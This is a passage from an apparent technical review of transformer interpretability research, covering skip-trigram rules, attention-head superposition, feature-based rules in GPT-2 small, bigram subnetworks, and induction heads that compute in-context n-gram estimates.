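Whether trained models use this ability is a separate question. Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models on a simplified version of sentences such as "When John and Mary … John gave … to", where the answer is "Mary". Each sequence contains two names, then one of them again, and the model has to predict the other. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads always predicted the right name.

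Adhikari's claim that skip-grams can't solve this task is true only if they ignore position. Suppose a name gains a point for appearing in the first or second place and loses one for appearing in the third. After "John Mary John", Mary has one point and every other name has none. These separate effects add up, so the experiment does not show that trained models go beyond skip-trigrams with positions.

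### Competition, repetition and position

The objection doesn't make the QK and OV tables wrong. Elhage and colleagues themselves note in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens. One can still describe the model with skip-trigrams by thinking of them as competing for attention. If w_j is the exponential of the attention score for token A_j, a head changes the score of C by

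Σ_j w_j × OV(A_j, C) / Σ_j w_j.

This is a weighted average of OV entries, while a list of independent skip-trigrams would give a sum. In the four-string task, B draws attention away from C and D in head 1, which removes their effects.

Competition is a fair description of how a head works, but it means that one can't understand each skip-trigram by itself. To know what "keep … in mind" does in a particular text, one also has to know which other tokens are present and how strongly they attract the head's attention. With 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams per head, so no one could check all the possible competitors of each. In practice one needs to know which tokens tend to occur together, and that information has to come from text rather than from the weights.

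Repeating a source token can also strengthen a skip-trigram's effect, but how much depends on the head's attention scores. Heads often attend to the start marker when nothing else in the context is relevant. Suppose the marker has an attention score of 0, a source token A has a score of 10, and the head ignores everything else. A single A already gets over 99.99% of the weight, so a second one changes almost nothing. If instead the marker has a score of 5 and A has a score of 0, one A gets 0.7% of the weight and two get 1.3% together, so the effect nearly doubles.

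A skip-trigram's strength can also depend on how far back its first token is, because a head can give distant tokens lower attention scores. For example, "keep" is a much better clue to "mind" when it is two or three words back than when it is in an earlier paragraph. A table with one entry per pair of tokens doesn't show this variation.

No published study seems to have measured how much these complications matter in a one-layer model trained on ordinary text. One could replace each attention weight with its average for the same pair of tokens, so that every skip-trigram had a fixed strength, and then compare the simplified model with the original by top-1 agreement and variational distance. A small distance would mean that the complications, though real, have little practical importance for such models.

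### Do heads share skip-trigrams?

A head makes errors when several skip-trigrams with the same source token need different outputs, as with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Anthropic's preliminary notes, *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), call such patterns "OV-incoherent". The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams of this kind occurred more often than they would by chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

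The researchers called this attention-head superposition. Superposition originally meant that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is possible if each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons and only a few features are active at a time. If attention heads do something similar, looking at one head at a time could be quite misleading.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gave a simpler explanation. Two heads turn out to be enough for a large number of skip-trigrams that share a source token. For the phrases with "keep", they would work like this:

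1. The first head always attends to the current token. At "in" it raises "mind", and at "at" it raises "bay", as if "keep" had appeared earlier.
2. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and does nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and exactly cancels the effect of the first head.

Together, the two heads make "mind" more likely after "in" only if "keep" came earlier, and they never make "bay" more likely after "keep … in". A model with two cooperating heads can therefore avoid the errors that a single head would have to make.

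This example also illustrates the problem with reading skip-trigrams from weights better than the four-string task does. The two heads only implement skip-trigrams, but none of those skip-trigrams appears in the tables. In the OV tables, "keep" has no effect on any output, and the entries for "in" and "at" look like bigrams that one head adds and the other subtracts. In the trained models, the division between heads was less neat, and each head handled some of the skip-trigrams.

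After finding the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the best name for what they had seen. At least part of it was a sensible two-step procedure that they had first mistaken for many patterns squeezed into too few heads.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a different example, in which the current token is always the same and the correct output depends on two earlier tokens. The two earlier tokens are numbers from 1 to 4, and each unordered pair has its own output. In a model with two heads, one head learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order.

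If the context contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so the context can't contain a 2, and the head raises the outputs for the pairs 1–3, 3–3 and 3–4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and it raises the outputs for 2–4, 3–4 and 4–4. The correct pair, 3–4, is the only one that both heads raise. Each head's contribution therefore depends partly on tokens it doesn't attend to.

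Calling this behavior superposition is questionable. According to the post, a single head can solve the task if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions. Such a head can attend to both numbers, and each number raises the outputs of all the pairs that contain it. The correct pair contains both numbers, so it gets the most support. The model therefore did not have to share the ten pairs between two heads.

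A later experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread is a cleaner test because the researchers set in advance how many heads the task required. They created five artificial heads with random weights, each attending to few tokens and affecting few outputs, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce their combined effect. The resulting arrangement closely resembled the one known from superposition in neurons. This makes it plausible that heads can share features in the strict sense, though it is little evidence of how often they do so in language models. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that a toy model of this kind was one reason Anthropic's team prioritized the question.

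Chris Olah, a co-author of both 2023 updates, has written that he thinks heads can exhibit superposition, though probably somewhat differently than neurons do. He expects the most important features to have a head of their own if the model is large enough.

*Gated Attention Blocks* describes a more readable replacement for the attention layer, trained to reproduce the original's input–output behavior with a penalty that favors using few connections. On toy data with OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, each pattern ended up in a single head. But the modified layer can do things that ordinary heads can't, so its structure doesn't prove that the original model had the same structure mixed together across its heads.

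Judging a model by single heads can also mislead in settings other than skip-trigrams. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that process nested brackets. They proved that one layer's attention pattern can be almost random while the network still works, and found that ordinary training produces very different solutions to the same task.

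### What a second layer adds

In a two-layer model, the heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output. Multiplying out the weights gives the bigram table, a term for each head, and a term for each pair of heads, one from each layer, in which the second-layer head moves information that the first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair carries information from two tokens back.

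With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. A model with L layers of H heads has (1 + H)^L terms, because a path can go through any one head in each layer or skip the layer. A model with 12 layers of 16 heads, like the one in most of Nguyen's experiments, has about 580 trillion terms, even without counting the MLP layers.

The attention scores in the second layer also become more complicated. Each score compares the residual stream at two positions, and the stream at each position is now the sum of an embedding and the outputs of 12 heads. Multiplying 13 terms by 13 terms gives another 169 terms for each head in the second layer. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, depending on whether a head uses an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Composition through values produces the virtual heads. Composition through queries or keys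 changes where a head attends, so an additional table of effects on the output can't describe it. It makes new algorithms possible, including induction heads, which continue sequences that have already appeared in the prompt.

Most of the terms may not matter in practice. Elhage and colleagues tested the virtual heads by holding all the attention weights in a two-layer model fixed and removing the paths that ran through two heads, which had only a small effect on the loss. After correcting a software bug, they also found more composition between heads than in their first analysis, where the only significant composition had seemed to be through keys, with a single head in the first layer. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

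Which terms matter also depends on the task. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on the task with two names. When he removed the first layer's output from the second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys lowered it by only 27%. In Elhage and colleagues' model, composition through keys mattered most.

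MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, are a bigger obstacle than the number of terms. In a one-layer model, one can still tabulate how much each token excites a neuron and how much the neuron changes the score of each output. But because the neuron's response is nonlinear, one can't multiply these two tables into a single table of how each token affects each output.

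## Extracting rules from larger trained models

Researchers can write the rules of a one-layer attention-only transformer in terms of tokens, but most heads in a deeper model read a residual stream that earlier layers have changed. By the sixth layer, the vector at "Toronto" might encode that the word names a Canadian city and that the passage is about hockey. A later head can respond to either fact, but a rule written in terms of tokens would need a separate version for every city and every way of bringing up hockey.

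### Features instead of tokens

Researchers therefore often replace tokens with features, which they usually find with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates each of a model's internal vectors x as a sum of a few vectors from a long fixed list:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here b is a constant vector, the vectors dᵢ are the features, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. Activations are never negative, and for any x nearly all are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for reconstructing x accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once. Researchers then label a feature, for example as "Canadian city", by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

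When rules use features, the single rule "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" covers Toronto, Vancouver and Calgary. But such rules no longer come from the weights alone, because the autoencoder learns its features from a sample of text and a person or another model has to label them. The autoencoder also reconstructs the vectors imperfectly.

### Ranking skip-gram rules in GPT-2 small

In 2025, researchers extracted rules of this kind from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They described the residual stream with an existing autoencoder that has 24,576 features. For the output of each head, they trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 2 billion tokens of web text.

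Each of their skip-gram rules links three features. If a key feature k is active at an earlier position and a query feature q is active at the current one, the rule predicts that an output feature of the head will be active. Two scores measure how well the features fit together:

attention score(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

value score(k) = u · (W_V d_k),

where u is the vector with which the autoencoder detects the output feature. These are entries of QK and OV tables with features in place of tokens.

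Each output feature has about 604 million possible pairs of q and k. The researchers narrowed them down in three steps.

1. They took the 100 key features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, they took the 100 query features with the highest attention scores, which gave 10,000 pairs.
3. They ranked the pairs by the product of the two scores. In a second version, they ranked them by how strongly the output feature would respond, on average over sample texts, to a small change in the pair's contribution to the attention score.

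For example, one output feature in the first layer is active in text about cars. Its rules combine an earlier token, "vehicle" or "truck", with a current token such as "cruise", "sober" or "seat".

The first step excludes any key feature that matters only by drawing attention away from others, because its value score can be near zero.

### How well the rules predict the features

The researchers tested the rules by using them to predict whether an output feature was active at one position in each text sequence. They sampled 100 output features per head and collected 300 sequences for each feature, 150 with its strongest activations and 150 in which it was inactive. They used a third of the sequences as the test set.

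Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted. A short list of rules can have high precision but misses many contexts in which a feature is active, so recall depends heavily on the number of rules. With about 100 rules, the researchers could describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers.

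This test is easier than it may seem. Half the test positions were active, so a rule that always predicted activity would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The inactive positions came from random text, which rarely resembles the text that activates the feature. The researchers acknowledge that this favors recall over precision. They also counted precision as 1 whenever a list of rules predicted no activity, which inflates the precision of short lists.

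Precision could be much lower in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. For example, a list of rules that detects 90% of activations and wrongly predicts activation at 5% of inactive positions would have a precision of about 95% in the balanced test, but only about 2% if the feature were active at one position in a thousand.

The rules also predict features of a head's output, not next tokens. At 100 rules per feature, describing all 144 heads would take about 29 million rules, which would not cover the MLP layers.

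### Absence rules

In an absence rule, a token prevents an output that the other tokens would otherwise produce. For example, "Montreal … speaks" should raise "English" less than "Toronto … speaks" does, although both cities are in Canada. A head can produce this effect through the same competition for attention that complicates skip-trigrams in one-layer models.

One output feature in GPT-2 small activates at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" appears earlier. It stays inactive if the text contains "twitter".

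| Key feature | Attention score with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The value score of "twitter" is so close to zero that the token hardly lowers the output feature directly. It lowers the feature indirectly, because the head attends to it instead of "://".

Someone who reads only the texts that activate this feature will see many web addresses and label it "end of a web address". They won't see the exception, because none of those texts contains an active suppressor. Noticing that "twitter" is missing wouldn't help much. If a word occurred in 10% of the texts that match a pattern and had no effect on the feature, a list of 20 examples would still lack it 12% of the time.

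The researchers checked the effect in two ways. Texts that contained both the skip-gram pattern and a suppressor had lower activations on average than texts with only the pattern. For first-layer features, they also added the suppressing token to the start of a text one to four times, and the activation fell further with each copy. This is better evidence than comparing existing texts, which may differ in other ways. But any added token can take some attention, so the fair comparison is with a neutral token added equally often.

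The researchers report absence rules, meaning that a suppressor exists for the feature, for more than a quarter of first-layer features and a larger share in higher layers. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that match a feature's skip-gram pattern also contain a suppressor.

The first count uses a rough criterion. For each output feature, the researchers took the top-ranked pair of q and k and looked for another key feature with a negative value score and a higher attention score with q. (Their written definition puts the negative score on k itself, evidently by mistake, since in the example it belongs to "twitter".) Because there are 24,576 candidates, the search can find suppressors that almost never occur together with the pattern. But it misses suppressors with a small positive value score, which also weaken the output if they take attention from a key with a large one, and it ignores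 all lower-ranked pairs. The share of features with an absence rule that matters in practice could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

### Counting rules

A counting rule depends on how often a token occurs. Suppose an attention head gives each "games" in the context a quarter of the attention it gives the start marker, and ignores all other tokens. One occurrence then gets 20% of the attention, two together get 33%, and three together get 43%. An output feature that requires 40% is active only if "games" occurs at least three times.

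A head can also compare two counts. If it attends equally to all opening and closing brackets, and each opening bracket raises an output by the same amount that each closing bracket lowers it, the output is positive exactly when there are more opening brackets than closing ones.

The researchers found a few counting rules in GPT-2 small, including one for a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. They did not estimate how common such rules are. Reading examples is misleading here too, because the texts that activate the feature most all mention games, which suggests the label "text about games". Both this label and a skip-gram rule for "games" ignore how many times the word appears.

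### Programs in place of attention heads

Rules that predict the activations of part of a model may still fail when they replace that part. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tested this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* by replacing attention patterns with the output of short Python programs. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where an attention head attends in children's stories and asked it to write a program that computes the same attention weights from the text alone.

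They first measured how closely the programs matched the original attention patterns. Their score adds up the smaller of the two attention weights for each pair of tokens and divides the total by the sum of the larger weights. The best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. If the program's attention weights sum to 1 at each position, these scores correspond to variational distances of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12.

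Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each head from the whole collection. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 small, Claude had written that program for a different head. Choosing afterwards inflates the scores, but they made only one choice per head. Nguyen chose a new rule at every position, so luck could inflate those scores much more.

They then ran the models with programs replacing some heads' attention patterns, starting with the highest-scoring heads. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.

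In TinyLlama, replacing attention heads with programs was no better than deleting the same heads until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little. The programs also determine only where a head attends. The original weights still determine what information it moves, so even a perfect program would explain only part of what the head does.

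### Bigram subnetworks

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) started from a known rule and searched for weights that can carry it out. A bigram subnetwork is a subset of a model's weights that makes bigram predictions when all other weights are set to zero.

To find one, they froze the trained weights and multiplied each by its own mask value between 0 and 1. They then adjusted the mask values to minimize

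cross-entropy(bigram distribution, masked model) + λ × average mask value.

The second term rewards removing weights, and a larger λ removes more of them. The search gradually pushed every mask value toward 0 or 1, so that by the end each weight was either kept or removed. The search left the embedding, unembedding and normalization weights untouched, and the counts below exclude them.

The first test is agreement. Chang and Bergen correlated surprisals (negative log-probabilities of the actual next tokens) with those of the bigram rule.

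| Model | Weights kept | Share of weights | Correlation, subnetwork | Correlation, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The correlation rises a little further with more weights and levels off at around 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. The subnetwork therefore makes up a smaller share of larger models.

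The first MLP layer holds more of the kept weights than any other layer. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, MLP layers contain 82% of the subnetwork and attention layers 18%. Bigram predictions depend only on the current token, so it makes sense that attention plays a small part. But the search also favors the first MLP layer in untrained models, so the concentration there may partly reflect the architecture and the search rather than what the model learned.

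In the full models, the first layer moves the vectors from representing the current token toward representing the next one, and the subnetworks reproduce this change. To measure it, Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the model's final vectors and calculated how far the maps rotated them. In the subnetwork of the smaller Pythia model, the first layer reduced the median rotation from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size showed a much smaller change or none.

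As a second test, Chang and Bergen removed the bigram subnetwork and kept the rest of the model. The model's loss rose drastically, and its text consisted of one frequent token repeated. Removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. They had also trained an "optimal" subnetwork to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible, and removing it did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork. In the larger Pythia model, the optimal subnetwork contains 38% of the bigram subnetwork, 15 times as much as expected by chance.

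The weights are important, but the damage from removing them doesn't show that they matter specifically for bigram predictions. Every later layer depends on what the first layer adds to the residual stream, so removing first-layer weights could disrupt many computations. The random comparison also doesn't control for the size of the weights, and removing larger weights usually has a larger effect.

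Another experiment by Chang and Bergen makes the agreement result less convincing. They kept the trained embeddings of the larger Pythia model, replaced all its layers with random weights and searched again. The best subnetwork reached a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. A search over hundreds of millions of weights can evidently find a bigram predictor even in random layers. However, this comparison used no penalty on the number of weights, and without one the search keeps about half of them, so the result doesn't show that random layers contain subnetworks as small as those in the table. Chang and Bergen don't claim that a trained model first makes a bigram prediction internally and then refines it.

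They also found subnetworks throughout training, long after the full model had moved away from bigram predictions. In the larger Pythia model, they estimate that a subnetwork of 500,000 weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 around step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. This supports the view that transformers keep the short rules they learn early, but in a less compact form.

### Neurons that detect tokens and n-grams

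Earlier work had connected single MLP neurons to particular tokens. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion weights. A neuron in these models outputs zero unless its input is positive, which makes it easy to record when the neuron is active.

Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the times each of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, a small fraction of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. All the detectors were in the first half of the model, the only part the researchers searched. Most groups were variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Different layers mostly covered different tokens, so together the detectors covered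 more than 10,000 tokens. Results for pairs and triples of tokens were similar.

An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Comparing this vector with the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. The "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely, much as a bigram table would, and "weather" itself less likely. More than 80% of the detectors make the tokens they detect less likely, which would help turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next.

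The evidence comes from activation statistics and from reading the weights. Voita and colleagues did not switch the neurons off, so it is unknown how much the predictions depend on them. The detectors are spread over many layers, while the bigram subnetworks are concentrated in the first MLP layer. These findings are compatible because a subnetwork can be sufficient for bigram predictions without including every part of the model that contributes to them.

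### MLP layers that one can multiply out

To get around the nonlinear response of ordinary MLP neurons, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, changed the architecture. In their bilinear layers, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x:

neuron(x) = (w · x)(v · x).

Suppose x is the sum of the current token's embedding b and a vector a that a head has moved from an earlier token with attention weight α. Multiplying out gives

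(w · b)(v · b) + α[(w · a)(v · b) + (w · b)(v · a)] + α²(w · a)(v · a).

The first term depends only on the current token and contributes to bigrams. The middle term depends on both tokens and contributes to skip-trigrams.

Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, without normalization so that the expansion would be exact. The direct path from embedding to unembedding contained clear bigrams, such as "thank you" and "each other". The MLP layer contributed more to ambiguous word beginnings, such as "capt", which can continue as "captured" or "captain". In 99 of one attention head's 100 largest skip-trigram weights for predicting a quotation mark, the earlier token was a verb of speech, such as "said" or "shouted", and the current token was a comma or colon.

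This test only involves reading weights. The listed values leave out the attention weight α, so a large value has little effect if the head rarely attends to the verb. The result is plausible because it fits how stories introduce speech, but Pearce and colleagues didn't check how well the listed skip-trigrams predict the model's behavior.

For deeper bilinear models, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of tokens and tests the result by predicting activations. In a six-layer TinyStories model, one output feature combines a negation with the sentiment of the text. The feature activates when the preceding text favors words like "bad" and the current token is "not", and it makes words like "good" more likely.

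For any output feature, a bilinear layer's contribution is a weighted sum of squares, each measuring how strongly the input points in one direction. Two such directions predicted the negation feature's activation with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers picked this example by hand, but two directions gave correlations above 0.75 for most features in three models. All these correlations cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower for inactive features.

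Few existing language models use bilinear layers, but a model can be fine-tuned to use them. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama this way. After fine-tuning on 500 million tokens, the converted model had a validation loss of 2.354, compared with 2.294 for the original architecture after fine-tuning on 105 million tokens. They warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, so rules found in the converted model may not hold for the original.

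## Statistics counted from the prompt itself

Nguyen's rules count matches only in the training text, so their predictions don't depend on how often a pattern has occurred in the prompt. In the story about Roxy the rhinoceros, "oxy" follows "R" each time the name appears. After two or three occurrences, "oxy" is a safe guess after the next "R", but a rule that searches the training text for "R" still counts every other continuation found there.

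A rule can also use an in-context n-gram, which has the same formula as an ordinary n-gram but takes all its counts from the prompt. In the prompt A B A C A B A, B follows A twice and C follows it once, and the last A has no successor yet. The in-context bigram estimate is therefore 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. It would be the same even if neither B nor C ever followed A in the training text.

### How two attention layers count bigrams

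Two attention heads, one in each of two layers, can compute this estimate.

1. At each position, a head in the first layer attends to the position before it and copies the token there. Position 2 then holds its own token, B, and the information that A came before it.
2. A head in the second layer compares the current token, A, with the copied tokens. It finds a match at every position that comes directly after an A.
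3. This head divides its attention equally among the matching positions and averages the tokens that stand there.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Copied previous token | none | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention from position 7 in the second layer | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average is two parts B and one part C, as required. The second-layer head is the induction head. If the current token has occurred only once before, the head copies the token that followed it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* calls a head that averages over all earlier occurrences a "statistical induction head", and proves that a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer can contain one.

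The proof lets the attention scores grow without limit, because with finite scores the positions that don't match always keep some of the attention. It must also account for the last step of an ordinary transformer, which exponentiates the output scores and normalizes them into probabilities. Output scores of 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A would become probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Multiplying the output scores by a constant reduces the error, and in practice this is enough to come close to the best possible loss.

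A single attention layer can't follow these steps. Its heads have access only to the embedding of each token, so the vector at position 2 encodes "B" but not the A before it. A head can find the earlier A's but not the tokens that followed them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a one-layer transformer needs exponentially larger vectors than a two-layer one to do the same task. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained a one-layer transformer on such data, and it never reached the bigram solution.

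### Longer contexts and partial matches

In the example, the last two tokens are B A. This pair has occurred once before, followed by C, so the in-context trigram estimate gives C a probability of 1, while the bigram estimate favors B. A transformer can compute the trigram estimate if the first layer supplies each position with its last two tokens and the induction head attends only where both match.

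A single match is weak evidence, and prompts are so short that long contexts rarely have more than one. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that an induction head smooths its counts automatically if its attention scores stay finite. If a match with the current token adds β to a position's attention score, it multiplies that position's weight by e^β. Positions without a match keep a weight of 1. This gives the following predictions for the bigram example (leaving out the first position, which has no previous token).

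| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| very large | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When β is 0, the head predicts from each token's frequency in the prompt, regardless of the context. As β grows, the prediction approaches the exact bigram estimate.

With two tokens of context, a position can match both, one or neither. If each matching token adds 2 to the score, the predicted probabilities in the example are 0.84 for C, 0.11 for B and 0.05 for A. C is still the most likely because it followed the only full match, but B gets some probability because it followed an A elsewhere.

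This prediction is a mixture of rules very similar to Nguyen's. Multiplying out the weights gives the prompt counts for four of his templates: the unigram rule with a weight of 1, `+` and `+*` with weights of about 6.4 each, and `++` with a weight of about 40.8. The head can't reproduce deletions, because it compares tokens at fixed distances. Nguyen's method doesn't specify how to combine the templates, but the head combines them by a formula fixed in advance. A template's share of the prediction depends only on its weight and number of matches.

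The start marker provides another kind of smoothing. If the induction head always gives the marker some attention, and the marker adds the same amount to every token's score, the effect is the same as adding a constant to every count. With a constant of 1, the bigram estimates in the example become 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. These estimates are the best possible predictions if a random process generated the sequence and every set of next-token probabilities was equally likely beforehand.

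D'Angelo and colleagues tested trained transformers, including standard ones, on artificial sequences and report that the models use whichever kind of smoothing is available to them. The models rely on partial matches when there is no start marker, but with one they match the best possible predictor when different contexts have unrelated continuations. When contexts that end in the same token also have similar continuations, the models combine both kinds of smoothing.

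### How many layers and heads are enough

Theorists usually study in-context counting on Markov chains. In a chain of order k, the next token depends only on the last k tokens, so an n-gram model with n = k + 1 describes it completely. Each training sequence comes from a new random chain, which the transformer must infer from the prompt. The table lists four designs that can compute the in-context estimate for contexts of k tokens.

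| Type of transformer | Layers | Heads in the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-only | 2 | k |
| Attention-only | roughly log₂ k | 1 |
| With MLP layers and normalization | 3 | 1 |
| With MLP layers and normalization | 2 | 1 |

*Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first three designs. In the design with k heads, each head copies the token from one particular distance. In the design with roughly log₂ k layers, each layer doubles the number of tokens that a position has information about, from one to two, then four, then eight.

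The two-layer design with a single head per layer comes from *What One Cannot, Two Can*. The first head has to combine k tokens into one average without losing their order, so it gives each token three times as much attention as the token after it. For the pair B A, the average is 0.75 B and 0.25 A, while for A B it is 0.75 A and 0.25 B.

At the last position of A B A C A B A, the first head takes a weighted average of the two tokens before the current one, A and B. The induction head needs an average of the last two tokens including the current one, B and A, which the MLP layer produces from the first head's output. Because the oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, the MLP can identify it with a threshold, remove it, and add the current token with the smallest weight. The result is 0.75 B and 0.25 A, the same average the first head computed at position 4. The induction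 head therefore attends to position 4 and predicts the token there, C.

The proof assumes that attention scores can grow without limit and that the model's numbers become more precise as k and the prompt length increase. It also replaces the usual exponentiation at the output. For a vocabulary of size S, the vectors need 6S + 3 numbers, which would be almost 200,000 for TinyStories, compared with 896 in Nguyen's model. A model of ordinary width would need a compressed version, which the proof doesn't cover.

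Still, trained models seem to learn something similar. When the researchers trained a two-layer, single-head transformer on chains of order 3, the first head attended only to the three previous tokens, with more attention on the older ones. In experiments by Rajaraman and colleagues with one head per layer, two-layer transformers could learn chains of order 4 and three-layer transformers chains of order 8, the highest order they tried.

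These results conflict with *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, where single-head models never did better than bigrams. That study used attention-only models, and Rajaraman and colleagues stress that their own models had to train for long enough, so either architecture or training time could explain the conflict. They also argue, under an assumption about which attention patterns models learn, that an attention-only transformer with one head per layer needs at least four layers for order 8. If so, the three-layer models need their MLP layers and normalization to handle order 8.

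### From uniform guesses to bigrams

A transformer that can represent an estimator may not learn it in training. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, two-layer attention-only transformers trained on random chains with two or three symbols first predicted every symbol with equal probability. They then quickly learned to predict from the frequency of each symbol in the prompt, which for A B A C A B A would give A 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7. The loss then barely improved for a long period before dropping suddenly to near the best possible value as the models switched to bigrams. By then, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. A model with three heads per layer went through the same stages on data from random trigram models and then reached the trigram solution.

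The unigram stage seems to delay the bigram solution rather than help models reach it. Models learned much faster and hardly paused when they were trained on chains in which symbol frequencies carried no information. This held even when they were tested on the original kind of chain.

A calculation for a simplified model suggests why. From the start of training, the second layer receives a signal to match identical tokens. The first layer receives no useful signal about which position to copy from until the second layer has begun to match them. In the meantime, the model can lower its loss by counting symbols.

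The calculation also predicts that while the first layer is learning to look back one token, it will start to look back three, five and other odd numbers of tokens, although these don't help. Real transformers showed the same pattern shortly before the loss dropped, which is good evidence that the simplified model captures part of what happens.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* gives a more general reason for the pauses. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion prove that a model which exactly computes an estimate from a shorter context is at a nearly flat point of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly reduce the loss.

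- To use one more token of context, a first-layer head has to copy the token and the induction head has to compare it. If neither happens yet, a small change to one of them has no effect without the other.
- Small changes to the parts already in use don't help either. In the earlier example, where "slept" follows "tired dog" 80% of the time and "big dog" 20%, a model that uses only "dog" predicts 50% and is equally wrong in opposite directions. Any change to how the model uses "dog" affects both cases equally, so the gain in one cancels the loss in the other.

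The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, and the gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. Because the proof describes the shape of the loss and not the path of training, it explains why a model that reaches the bigram estimate stays there for a while, but not why the model gets there or how it leaves.

The explanation fits an experiment in which the researchers trained a model with two first-layer heads on 32-token sequences of random trigram data with five symbols. At first, both heads attended equally to all previous tokens. During the next pause, both attended to the previous token, and by the end one of them attended to the token before that instead. Natural-language models also approach short n-grams before longer ones, but their stages overlap much more, perhaps because natural text contains many patterns whose frequencies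 differ widely.

### When the n-gram table is the same in every prompt

A transformer can also store n-gram probabilities in its weights, which is closer to what Nguyen's rules describe. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that transformers can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. One layer with n−1 heads is enough. Each head attends to one of the last n−1 positions, and the model looks up the resulting combination of tokens in a table. Using n−1 layers with one head each also works, as does a single layer with one head if the rest of the model is more complicated.

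The proofs require hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions, or sparse attention, which can give a position exactly zero weight. They don't cover the softmax attention of ordinary language models. The final vector also needs one entry for every possible context. With the TinyStories vocabulary, a trigram model would need about a billion entries, so the result gives little insight into how a real transformer could store such a table. Svete and Cotterell warn that checking where individual heads attend can't show whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model, because several designs can implement the same model.

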